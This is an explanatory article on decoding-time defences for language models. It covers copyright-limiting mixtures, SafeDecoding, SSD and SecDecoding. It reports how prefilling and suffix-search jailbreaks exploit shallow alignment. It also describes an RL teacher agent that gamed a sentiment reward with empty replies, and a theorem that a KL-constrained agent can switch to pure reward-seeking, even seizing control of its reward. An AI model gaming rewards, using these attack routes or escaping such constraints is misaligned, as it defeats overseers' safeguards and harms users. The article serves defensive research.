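### Models with different tokenizers

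Mixing two distributions token by token requires both models to have the same vocabulary. One model may have "tolling" as a single token while the other builds it from "toll" and "ing". TinyComma 1.8B, a small reference model that He and colleagues trained on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 so the two can be mixed directly. Comma 7B, a stronger openly licensed model, has its own tokenizer.

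For pairs of models with different tokenizers, a technique called ByteSampler converts both models' predictions into predictions about the next byte (in English text, usually one character). The probability that the next byte is "t" is the total probability of all the token sequences that continue the text with a "t". The conversion does not change how likely any text is. The rest of the method works as before, with an allowance per byte.

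A token of English averages about four bytes, so the same allowance per step gives roughly four times as much budget per word when each step is a byte rather than a token. He et al. state their allowances in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. At 0.5 nats per step, a 200-token reply (about 800 bytes) has a budget of 100 nats if the steps are tokens and about 400 if they are bytes.

### What the method achieved

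He and colleagues formed six pairs by combining each of their two reference models with each of three main models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. They prompted each pair with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the originals. Two of their six measures count continuations that share many words with the original, one compares three-word sequences, one adds up copied runs of at least six words, and two record the longest copied run, in words and in characters. For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the main and reference models the method closed, and averaged the six results.

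GPT-4.1 mini scored the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5 and checked the claims in short biographies of 183 people against web searches. The table gives results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, the only pair with matching tokenizers. The gap percentages are calculated from the published values of the six measures.

| Allowance per token | Copying gap closed | Longest copied run, in words | Fluency | Claims supported |
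|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 100% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 0.5 nats (0.7 bits) | over 99% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1.5 nats (2.2 bits) | over 99% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 48% |
| 3 nats (4.3 bits) | 94% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 53% |
| 5 nats (7.2 bits) | 80% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 53% |
| 10 nats (14.4 bits) | 55% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Main model alone | 0% | 10.7 | 4.0 | 52% |

He and colleagues summarise their results as closing up to 75% of the gap. This understates the method, which closes 94% of the gap at 3 nats with no visible loss of quality. The 75% figure is the threshold they set for strong protection, and they report the best quality each method reaches above it.

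Above the threshold, Anchored Decoding had better fluency and factual accuracy than every competing method in all six pairs. The strongest competitor for the pair in the table was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from the small model. TokenSwap scored 3.8 for fluency, and 44% of its claims were supported. A system prompt telling the main model not to reproduce copyrighted text barely reduced copying.

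The evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1 70B, because the other two main models copied little to begin with. The longest copied run averaged 3.0 words for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama 4 Scout, compared with about 1.5 for the reference models, so the gap was already small in four of the six pairs.

A simple blocklist may also be a stronger alternative than these results suggest. He et al. built theirs by automatic retrieval, and it protected poorly unless they made it so strict that quality suffered. When Vijayavallabh put the protected works themselves on a blocklist, the share of words that a memorising model copied fell from 42% to 2%, with no measured loss of quality. But a blocklist doesn't protect works that aren't on it.

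Anchored Decoding also holds back some legitimate knowledge. A rare fact that only the main model has learned produces the same large log ratio as a memorised sentence, so the method cannot distinguish them. As the budget increased, accuracy in the biographies recovered quickly for well-known people and more slowly for obscure ones.

The method adds little overhead when the reference model is small. Adding TinyComma to Llama 3.1 70B increased the arithmetic by 2.6% and slowed generation by a factor of about 1.1. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower than the main model alone and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte. Nearly all of that delay came from computing the prefix debt; without it, the first byte took 0.19 seconds.

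He and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. Results got worse when they switched between the two models instead of mixing them, when they kept the allowance fixed, and when they made the whole budget available at the start. Leaving out the prefix debt made results slightly worse.

They tried max divergence as well, which turns the solution into a simple cap:

p(v) = min( c · m(v), 2^k · r(v) )

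Each token's probability is its probability under the main model multiplied by a constant c, but capped at 2^k times its probability under the reference model. In the *Goldfinch* example, an allowance of 0.77 bits limits "tolling" to 1.7%, compared with 23% under KL divergence. The cap gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than KL divergence did, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. He et al. prefer KL divergence because copyright cases usually depend on overall similarity, and they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive. That argument is weaker for safety, where a single bad reply can cause harm.

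### Good protection without a guarantee

At 3 nats per token the measured results look excellent, yet the formal guarantee does not rule out copying any of Vijayavallabh's passages.

The results are probably good because reciting a memorised passage uses a lot of the budget at every token. When the main model is certain of the next token, following it uses an amount equal to that token's surprisal under the reference model, typically about 3.2 nats in these passages. A smaller allowance per token tends to run out before the passage ends.

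Vijayavallabh tested this with nine pairs of models, each made up of a reference model and one that had memorised books. Copying began when the allowance per token reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passage's average surprisal per token, although two predictions that described the starting point in more detail failed. None of the more than 100,000 replies exceeded its budget. But whenever copying occurred, the budget was too large for the guarantee to rule it out.

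At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee limits the chance of producing a typical protected passage of 50 tokens to 63%. Whether the main model still helps at that budget depends on the sampling settings. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, Vijayavallabh's language-model judges found no improvement over the reference model alone. They did find an improvement at He and colleagues' own settings, a temperature of 0.7 with a repetition penalty. That improvement is consistent with the table, where 0.5 nats raises fluency from 3.0 to 3.5 but leaves factual accuracy at less than half the main model's. Nobody has shown that this method can provide both a strong guarantee and the main model's full quality.

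### The same mixture as a dial for alignment

The geometric mean also appears in a method that its designers built to adjust alignment training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the standard solution for preference training, q(y) ∝ b(y) · e^(R(y)/β), with b for the model before training, R for the reward and β for the penalty. Training with a penalty of β/λ instead would multiply the exponent by λ. Since e^(R(y)/β) is just the ratio q(y)/b(y), up to a constant, the result is

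q_λ(y) ∝ b(y) · ( q(y) / b(y) )^λ = b(y)^(1−λ) · q(y)^λ

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so anyone who has the model from before training and one trained version can imitate any other strength of training by changing λ. If the untrained model opens with "Sorry" 20% of the time and the trained one 90%, λ = ½ gives 60%, as if the penalty had been twice as large. Setting λ = 2 goes beyond the trained model and gives 99.7%.

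The formula is exact for whole replies, but applying it token by token is an approximation. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the mixtures with models retrained at each strength. In a test on summarising 1,000 Reddit posts, with another language model as the judge, their results generally agreed, even at values of λ well above 1.

Liu and colleagues also asked the chat model Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it said it did not condone crime, then offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. At λ = 10 it still advised against it, but its text began to lose coherence. Because the two models are the same size, the method needs twice the decoding time and memory of a single model. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture to diffusion models, which generate by removing noise in steps.

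At any single token, Anchored Decoding is this realignment with the main model in place of the trained model and w in place of λ. The effect is like fine-tuning the reference model towards the main model, with a penalty just strong enough to stay within the allowance. In the credit card example, a larger λ makes the output safer because the starting model is the unsafe one. Anchored Decoding starts from the safe model, so a larger w adds risk, and the program recalculates w at every token to keep that risk within the budget.

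### From copying to jailbreaks

He et al. tested Anchored Decoding on copying, not on jailbreaks, though they suggest enforcing safety policies as one future use. They asked the model to continue ordinary excerpts and did not search for prompts that would defeat the method.

The reference model, TinyComma, is safe because it never saw the protected text. That has little bearing on harmful requests, and TinyComma is a base model that was not trained to refuse them.

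A developer also cannot count on the reference model's lack of skill to limit the constrained model. He et al. tested a standard set of programming problems with a budget of 1.5 nats per token. TinyComma alone solved 2% of them on the first try, the main model 51%, and the constrained model 49%. This keeps the constrained model useful, but it means the model can do tasks that the reference model almost cannot do. The same budget could presumably allow harmful skills too.

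The prefix debt would not obviously help either, because it is meant to detect passages the main model has memorised, and a newly written harmful request may not contain any. To stop a jailbreak, the reference model would have to make a refusal a likely response to the attacker's prompt, which is a reason to use one trained to refuse.

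## Mixing in the probabilities of a safety-tuned model

Several decoding methods use a second model, the expert, that has been fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. At each token, they calculate how the expert's probabilities differ from another model's and shift the output probabilities in that direction, often past the expert's own. Unlike Anchored Decoding, they set no budget and give no guarantee. SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) changes only the first two tokens of a reply, because alignment training mostly affects the opening words.

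### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues measured where in a reply an aligned model differs from its base version. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

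Making a model begin its reply with a refusal is almost enough to make it look safe. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin with "I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a passage that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

The same tendency helps attackers. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the aligned chat version with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Programs that search for jailbreak suffixes also exploit this tendency, usually by looking for a suffix that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" as likely as possible, since the rest of the harmful answer tends to follow.

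According to Qi and colleagues, training leaves the later tokens nearly unchanged because of the examples it uses. People who write model replies for training don't start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse halfway through. In preference training, the model learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise.

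Bach and colleagues argue that the training algorithm leaves learning incomplete towards the end of a reply. Training changes the parameters according to the gradient, which indicates how each parameter affects the error. An early token influences the prediction of every later token, while a late token contributes only its own error, so in their account the gradient signal weakens along the reply.

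Qi and colleagues observed larger gradients at early tokens when they fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples, but they attribute this to the larger errors there. They also showed that fine-tuning can easily change the model's behaviour at later tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples. Half of the time, the reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Prefilling attacks then succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. If so few such examples can deepen alignment, their absence from normal training probably matters at least as much as weak gradients at later tokens.

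### SafeDecoding

To build the expert, Xu and colleagues start with 36 harmful requests from 18 categories and have the model write replies to them. GPT-4 checks the replies and keeps only clear refusals, at most 72. Fine-tuning on these takes less than a minute. They use the model's own refusals because fine-tuning on a public dataset would give the expert a different style, and the two models' lists of likely first words might then have little in common.

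At each of the first two tokens, the program ranks the vocabulary by probability under both models. It goes down the two lists in parallel until they share at least five tokens, and only those tokens remain available. The original model's list favours fluent and useful replies, and the expert's favours safe ones. Each remaining token v then gets the value

p(v) + α · ( p_expert(v) − p(v) )

where p is the original model's probability and α sets the strength. Xu and colleagues use α = 3. After two tokens, the original model continues alone. Applying the rule throughout would slow generation down and make replies too cautious.

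The jailbroken model from the earlier examples gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2. If the jailbreak also works fairly well on the expert, the expert might give them 0.6 and 0.4. An expert that resists the jailbreak might give them 0.1 and 0.9.

| α | "Sure", wavering expert | "Sorry", wavering expert | "Sure", firm expert | "Sorry", firm expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
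| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 2.3 |

At α = 1 the formula reproduces the expert's probabilities. Above 1 it continues past them in the direction that leads from the original model to the expert. An expert can therefore be useful even if it only weakly favours refusal compared with the original model. The expert in this example would probably comply on its own, but at α = 3 the formula gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8. "Sorry" wins at this setting whenever the expert gives "Sure" a probability below 0.7, so the expert only has to lower the original probability of "Sure" by a little over 0.1. But a small, meaningless difference between the models on a harmless question can also turn the reply into a refusal.

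With a firm expert, the overshoot produces negative values, which cannot be probabilities. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the values to add up to one. Dividing by the total would not remove the negative value here, because −1.3 and 2.3 already add up to one. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest softmax, which turns any numbers into positive probabilities. It gives "Sorry" about 97% and "Sure" 3%. But softmax also flattens values that are already valid probabilities. At α = 1 it would turn the firm expert's 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.69 and 0.31, so the rule would no longer reproduce the expert. These problems don't affect greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests, because it always picks the token with the highest value, and softmax doesn't change which token that is.

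### Six attacks

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on several open models. The table shows attack success rates for Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has much stronger safety training.

| Attack | How it works | Vicuna, undefended | Vicuna, defended | Llama-2, undefended | Llama-2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix using gradients | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
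| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | Has another language model revise the prompt | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | Uses a ready-made story template | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | Uses a semi-automatically written set of prompts | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer templates | Uses jailbreak templates collected online | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

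In these figures, an attack counts as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, which favours a method that works by producing such phrases. Xu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. For Vicuna under GCG, the average fell from 4.7 to 1.12, so the method did make those replies less harmful.

The two judges give different results for Guanaco, another open model. Under DeepInception, SafeDecoding reduced the keyword score from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. One likely reason is that the model sometimes refused first and then complied anyway, which Xu and colleagues report in 31 of 250 replies. A keyword judge counts such replies as successful defences because they contain a refusal.

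The results also depend on how readily the original model refuses. Under SafeDecoding, Dolphin, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to be uncensored, still complied with 66% of plain harmful requests, down from 90%. The DeepInception attack worked every time with or without the defence.

Using the expert alone would be simpler, but it would be less resistant to attack and less helpful. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against the mixture. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, the expert scored 3.46 out of 10 because it tended to refuse even harmless requests. The mixture scored 6.63 and the original model 6.70. SafeDecoding increased the time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

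### When the harmful turn comes later

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows the limits of any rule for the opening tokens. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the rest of the answer is still certain to follow if that token is present. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these two probabilities, which is zero, so the model looks perfectly safe, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer.

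The same happens with decoding rules. In the two-token example, a rule that lowers the probability of "Sure" to 1% reduces the overall chance of harm to about 2%, but an attacker who prefills "Sure" raises it back to 95%.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SafeDecoding against prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, using a language model as the judge. On Llama-2-7B, the attacks succeeded 33% to 35% of the time, with or without SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, they succeeded 66% to 69% of the time without it and 65% to 69% with it.

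Keeping the rule on for longer would probably not stop attacks that turn a reply harmful after its opening. SafeDecoding's expert was trained only on refusals that begin at the first word. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, it is likely to continue much as the original model does. The difference between the two models' probabilities is then close to zero, so multiplying it by α has little effect. Defending against these attacks requires both a rule that stays active and an expert that can break off mid-reply.

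The problem can also occur when the attacker doesn't control the start of the reply. The 31 replies that refused and then complied came from ordinary prompts. An attacker could also ask for something harmless first, such as a short history of locks, and then for the break-in instructions. The reply would then start with harmless text that no rule should block.

### Drafting with a small, deeply aligned model

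Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, or SSD, gets its expert by applying Qi and colleagues' deeper training to a small model. Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to break off harmful answers and refuse. They used it to guide Vicuna-7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which share TinyLlama's vocabulary. This avoids retraining the large model, but it makes the expert much less capable than the model it guides. When they tried SafeDecoding's formula with a single value for the strength α, a high value badly damaged the large model's performance at mathematics and a low value did not stop prefilling attacks.

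SSD builds on speculative sampling, a common way to speed up large models. The small model drafts a few tokens (three in SSD), and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check and replaces that one, and the small model drafts again from there. SSD checks the draft against a mixture of the two models' probabilities instead of the large model's alone.

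The check also provides a warning signal with no added overhead. After every seven tokens, the program computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the mixture accepted. On harmless questions, the two models mostly agree and the ratio is high. On harmful questions, the ratio drops because the large model tends to comply while the small model tends to refuse.

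If the match ratio is above a threshold, initially 0.6, the program uses intersection mode. In this mode it chooses only from tokens near the top of both models' lists, and it gives the small model little weight (α = 0.3 for Llama-2). If none of the large model's highest-ranked tokens are on the shared list, the program uses the large model's own list, so that the small model cannot exclude a word it is too weak to predict.

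If the ratio falls below the threshold, the program switches to union mode, which merges the top ten tokens of both models and raises α to 0.8. The union keeps a refusal that is likely only under the small model, whereas an intersection would drop it. The published pseudocode reverses the threshold comparison, but the text is clear. With the firm expert from the table above, "Sure" has probability 0.59 at α = 0.3 and 0.24 at α = 0.8, so the switch can determine whether the model complies.

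The next table gives success rates for prefilling with 20 tokens. The last column covers models that Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned directly with the deeper training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the small expert was Llama 3.2 1B.

| Model | Undefended | SafeDecoding | SSD | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
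| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | not tested | 5.9% | 1.5% |

SSD therefore transfers most of the benefit of deeper training without retraining the large model. It also preserved far more ability than direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% without a defence, 75.2% with SSD and 10.3% after direct fine-tuning. Llama-2-13B lost a larger share of its score with SSD, falling from 32.3% to 26.5%.

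Over-refusal hardly increased. On XSTest, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of the time without a defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding.

SSD protected Vicuna less well than SafeDecoding did against prompt-based jailbreaks. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time and GCG 10% under SSD, compared with 4% and 0% under SafeDecoding. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style.

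SSD also has a gap when a reply turns harmful late. Whenever a block of seven tokens ends without a change of mode, the threshold drops by 0.1, because the two models naturally become more alike as a reply goes on. After six such blocks, or 42 tokens, the threshold is zero and even a very low match ratio can hardly trigger union mode. If the model itself begins with a long harmless passage and then turns harmful, only the weaker mixture would be in place. The prefilling tests could not reveal this gap because the count started after the prefill, when the threshold was still 0.6.

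### Transferring the difference between two small models

*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on tests of three models fine-tuned to be safer. Some jailbreaks still worked, but even in those cases fine-tuning had raised the probability of refusal words within the first five tokens. The increase was too small to alter the text, though a program can measure and amplify it.

Their method, SecDecoding, uses two versions of a small model, one before safety fine-tuning and one after. The fine-tuning data consists of 36 harmful requests with refusals and 18 harmless questions with the small model's own answers, which keep the two versions similar on ordinary topics. At each token, the program adds the difference between their logits to the logit of the large target model:

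new s(v) = s_target(v) + α · ( s_expert(v) − s_base(v) )

Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the new probability of v is proportional to

p_target(v) · ( p_expert(v) / p_base(v) )^α

This can never be negative. It also resembles the realignment formula of Liu and colleagues, which replaces the reward with the ratio between the probabilities of a trained and an untrained model. Here the ratio comes from a pair of small models and steers a large one that never had this training.

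The strength α varies during the reply:

α = 10 · (1 − e^(−10d)) · e^(−0.05(t − 1))

The first factor sets the maximum. In the second, d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two small models' probabilities for a fixed list of words that typically signal refusal or consent, excluding words that both models give a very low probability. The third factor weakens the signal as the token's position t increases, halving about every 14 tokens.

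Suppose the jailbroken target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, the small base model gives it 0.7 and the small expert 0.5, with the rest going to "Sorry" in each case. Then d is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and α is about 9.8 at the first token. The odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 7 to 3 in the base model and even in the expert, so the program multiplies the target's odds of 4 to 1 by (3/7)^9.8. The probability of "Sure" falls from 80% to about 0.1%, even though the expert gives it 50%. If fine-tuning had only moved the small model from 0.7 to 0.69, as it might on a harmless question, α would be 1.8 and the probability of "Sure" would fall only to about 79%.

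The weight d addresses a weakness of this kind of arithmetic. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on secure code, points out that a ratio or difference between two models shows how strongly the expert prefers a token relative to the base model, but not whether the expert is confident at that step. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 has the same ratio as a rise from 0.3 to 0.9, but the expert is likely to choose the token only in the second case. Because SecDecoding computes d from absolute probabilities, changes like the first have little effect on it, at least when no larger changes accompany them.

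Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of Qwen2 and Llama 3, with small models of 1.5 and 1 billion parameters. All except Qwen2-7B were uncensored versions. The first three columns of figures are averages over seven attacks. The last two columns are for DAN, a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompts that users shared online.

| Target model | Undefended | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | DAN, undefended | DAN, SecDecoding |
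|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% | 97% | 44% |

The averages suggest that two tiny models can restore refusals in a model about 70 times their size, which SafeDecoding's own expert largely failed to do. That comparison is less reliable than it looks because Wang, Liu and colleagues lacked the computing resources to tune SafeDecoding's settings extensively. The DAN results show that an average of 1% on one set of attacks does not carry over to another.

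The way they scored replies is a more serious problem. The judge checked only the first 32 tokens for refusal phrases, so a reply that began with "I'm sorry" and then gave the harmful instructions would have counted as safe. They also did not test prefilling. They report success with GPT-3.5, but its attack success rates without the defence exactly match those for Qwen2-7B on all five attacks, which looks like a copying error.

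SecDecoding had little effect on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Qwen2-7B went from 64.0% to 64.3% and Llama 3 8B from 64.3% to 63.6%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen2-7B lost less than a point, but Llama 3 8B fell from 51.9% to 43.2% and Llama 3 70B from 66.2% to 54.4%.

The small models can come from a different family than the target, but this requires converting tokens between vocabularies. With a Llama helper, most attacks on the two Qwen models succeeded less than 5% of the time, but SAP30 succeeded 9% and 14% of the time. Sometimes the helper and the target tend to refuse in different words. The signal can then lower the probability of both wordings and make an unsafe token more likely.

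Like SSD, SecDecoding can use its small expert to draft tokens, which can offset the time added by the safety rule. Qwen2-72B generated 3.7 tokens per second without a defence, 2.5 with SecDecoding alone and 5.6 with drafting added. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 7.2, 2.3 and 7.2. SSD reduced the time per token by 8% on Vicuna and 29% on Llama-2-13B. These comparisons somewhat favour the defences, since the undefended models apparently ran without drafting, which would have made them faster too.

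### Keeping the contrast on for the whole reply

Bach and colleagues tested a rule that does not fade. It needs no specially trained expert, because it compares the aligned model with its own base version. At every token, the program finds the words to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and lowers their logits:

new s(v) = s_aligned(v) − α · ( s_base(v) − s_aligned(v) )

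This method applies SafeDecoding's overshoot to logits, and only to the words that the base model favours. It moves the aligned model further from the base model. Most of the affected words are harmless. On harmful requests, the most common were an end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets and other punctuation. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment shifts a model's whole style instead of suppressing particular dangerous words.

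On Llama 3.1 8B, the rule reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. The divergence from the base model normally falls from 1.8 to 0.5. With the rule, it was about 10 at the start of the reply and still about 6 near the twentieth token. Alignment training had evidently left a difference at the later positions that was too small to change the outcome until the rule amplified it.

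However, these prefills were only four tokens long. Bach and colleagues did not report how the decoding rule performs against the full-length prefills in their main experiments, which succeeded against the undefended model 90.1% of the time. They used the rule mainly to check their explanation, then moved on to a training method because running two models at every token takes a lot of computation. The training method reduced the success rate of full-length prefills to 14.8%.

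The measured loss of ability was small. Seven of nine benchmarks changed by less than one point, MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. But most of these benchmarks are multiple choice or require only a very short answer, so they would not detect damage to longer writing, which always-on contrastive decoding can cause.

Raising α does not help any of these rules if a jailbreak shifts the expert as much as the model it is compared with, because the difference between the two is then close to zero at every token. Wang, Liu and colleagues accordingly name the small models' ability to recognise disguised requests as the main limit on SecDecoding.

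## When the reference model cannot be trusted

Distance limits and mixing rules work only if the reference model is safe, and it may not be. It may be only an imitation of the people whose behaviour the developer trusts, the attacker's prompt may corrupt it along with the main model, or someone may have sabotaged it before the developer obtained it.

### An imitation of the trusted source

A developer might trust a group of careful people, but a decoding rule can't ask those people for the probability of every next word. It has to use a model trained to predict what they write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examined what a KL limit is worth when the reference model is such an imitation. (The first author is Michael K. Cohen, not the Cohen who proposed the clean-room definition.)

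Let t be the trusted people's distribution, r the imitation's and p the constrained model's. Training reduces KL(t ‖ r), which penalises the imitation heavily for ruling out something the trusted people do, but only lightly for leaving some probability on something they never do. The decoding rule limits KL(p ‖ r). Small values of both don't guarantee that p is close to t, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

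One action is enough to prove this. Suppose the trusted people (t) never take it, the imitation (r) takes it 1% of the time, and the constrained model (p) is identical to the imitation. Then KL(p ‖ r) is zero and KL(t ‖ r) is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, but KL(p ‖ t) is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 · log₂(0.01/0). Lowering the 1% can make KL(t ‖ r) arbitrarily small, but KL(p ‖ t) stays infinite as long as the probability is above zero.

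A 1% chance that the imitation takes an action people would never take might be tolerable in itself, but a budget allows the constrained model to raise that chance. The action has a surprisal of 6.6 bits under the imitation, so a budget of that size permits a model that takes it every time. The constraint's protection therefore depends on how much probability the imitation leaves on such actions.

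Cohen and colleagues studied this for an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a candidate description of the people it imitates. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler descriptions count for more. Programs that predict the people's actions badly lose weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average over all programs. No real computer can run this procedure, called Solomonoff induction, but theorists use it as an idealized model of prediction. A second system, the agent, learns to collect as much reward as possible while a KL limit keeps its behaviour close to the imitator's.

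The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a way of acting that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining life, is less than

K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program for each task: computing the reward, recognising the event, and computing a number that depends on the target reward level. The constant d covers a small amount of general-purpose code. The formula does not depend on how safely the people behaved or how much data the imitator has about them.

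To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take any program that describes the people and add an instruction to maximise the reward once the event happens. Suppose the instruction takes 100 bits. The altered program then starts with 2^−100 of the original's weight. Because the event has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can change the ratio between their weights. The same is true of every program in the collection, so when the event occurs, programs holding at least 2^−100 of the total weight predict that the people will now maximise the reward. An agent that maximises the reward therefore makes each sequence of actions at most 2^100 times as likely as the imitator does, so its divergence from the imitator is at most 100 bits.

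The agent uses those 100 bits once, for the switch, and can then pursue the reward indefinitely. An allowance of 0.1 bits per token reaches the same total in 1,000 tokens. The agent can also save its allowance by imitating people faithfully until a suitable event occurs. Because the proof limits the log ratio for every sequence of actions, not just on average, a limit on max divergence would not rule out this plan either.

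More training data helps very little. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a given time step is itself a new event, and there is always a later time step whose number has a short description, such as a large power of ten. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

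The theorem is alarming only if achieving near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think it often will be, because reward functions rarely capture everything their designers want. The surest way to keep a reward high may be to take control of the process that sets it.

A limit on total variation would be worse. The paper shows that it fails even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people, because the agent increases the probability of only those actions that score highest on the flawed reward.

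### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral AI. They set up a chat in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. Mixtral also served as the reference model. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) for each 256-token conversation.

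They enforced the budget token by token. At each step, the agent's network proposed a distribution and set the share of the remaining budget to use. The program averaged the proposal with Mixtral's distribution, using binary search to find the weight that used exactly that share. It then drew a token and deducted that token's log ratio from the budget. This rule is much like Anchored Decoding, but it uses an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, and it deducts the log ratio of the token drawn instead of the expected log ratio.

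With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty student reply counts as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more rewards. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none. A budget of 10 nats was too small for single spacing or reliably empty student replies, but the agent used nearly all of it moving towards the same pattern.

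GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The less training had moved the teacher away from plain Mixtral, the better it did.

| Pair compared | Winner on "better" | Winner on "more complex or unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mixtral and 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Plain Mixtral and 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

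A budget of 10 nats can make a pattern certain if the reference model gives it a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral assigns this behaviour a higher probability than its real frequency, as the theory predicts. They did not check this against the training data.

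Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but empty teacher replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should think about the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

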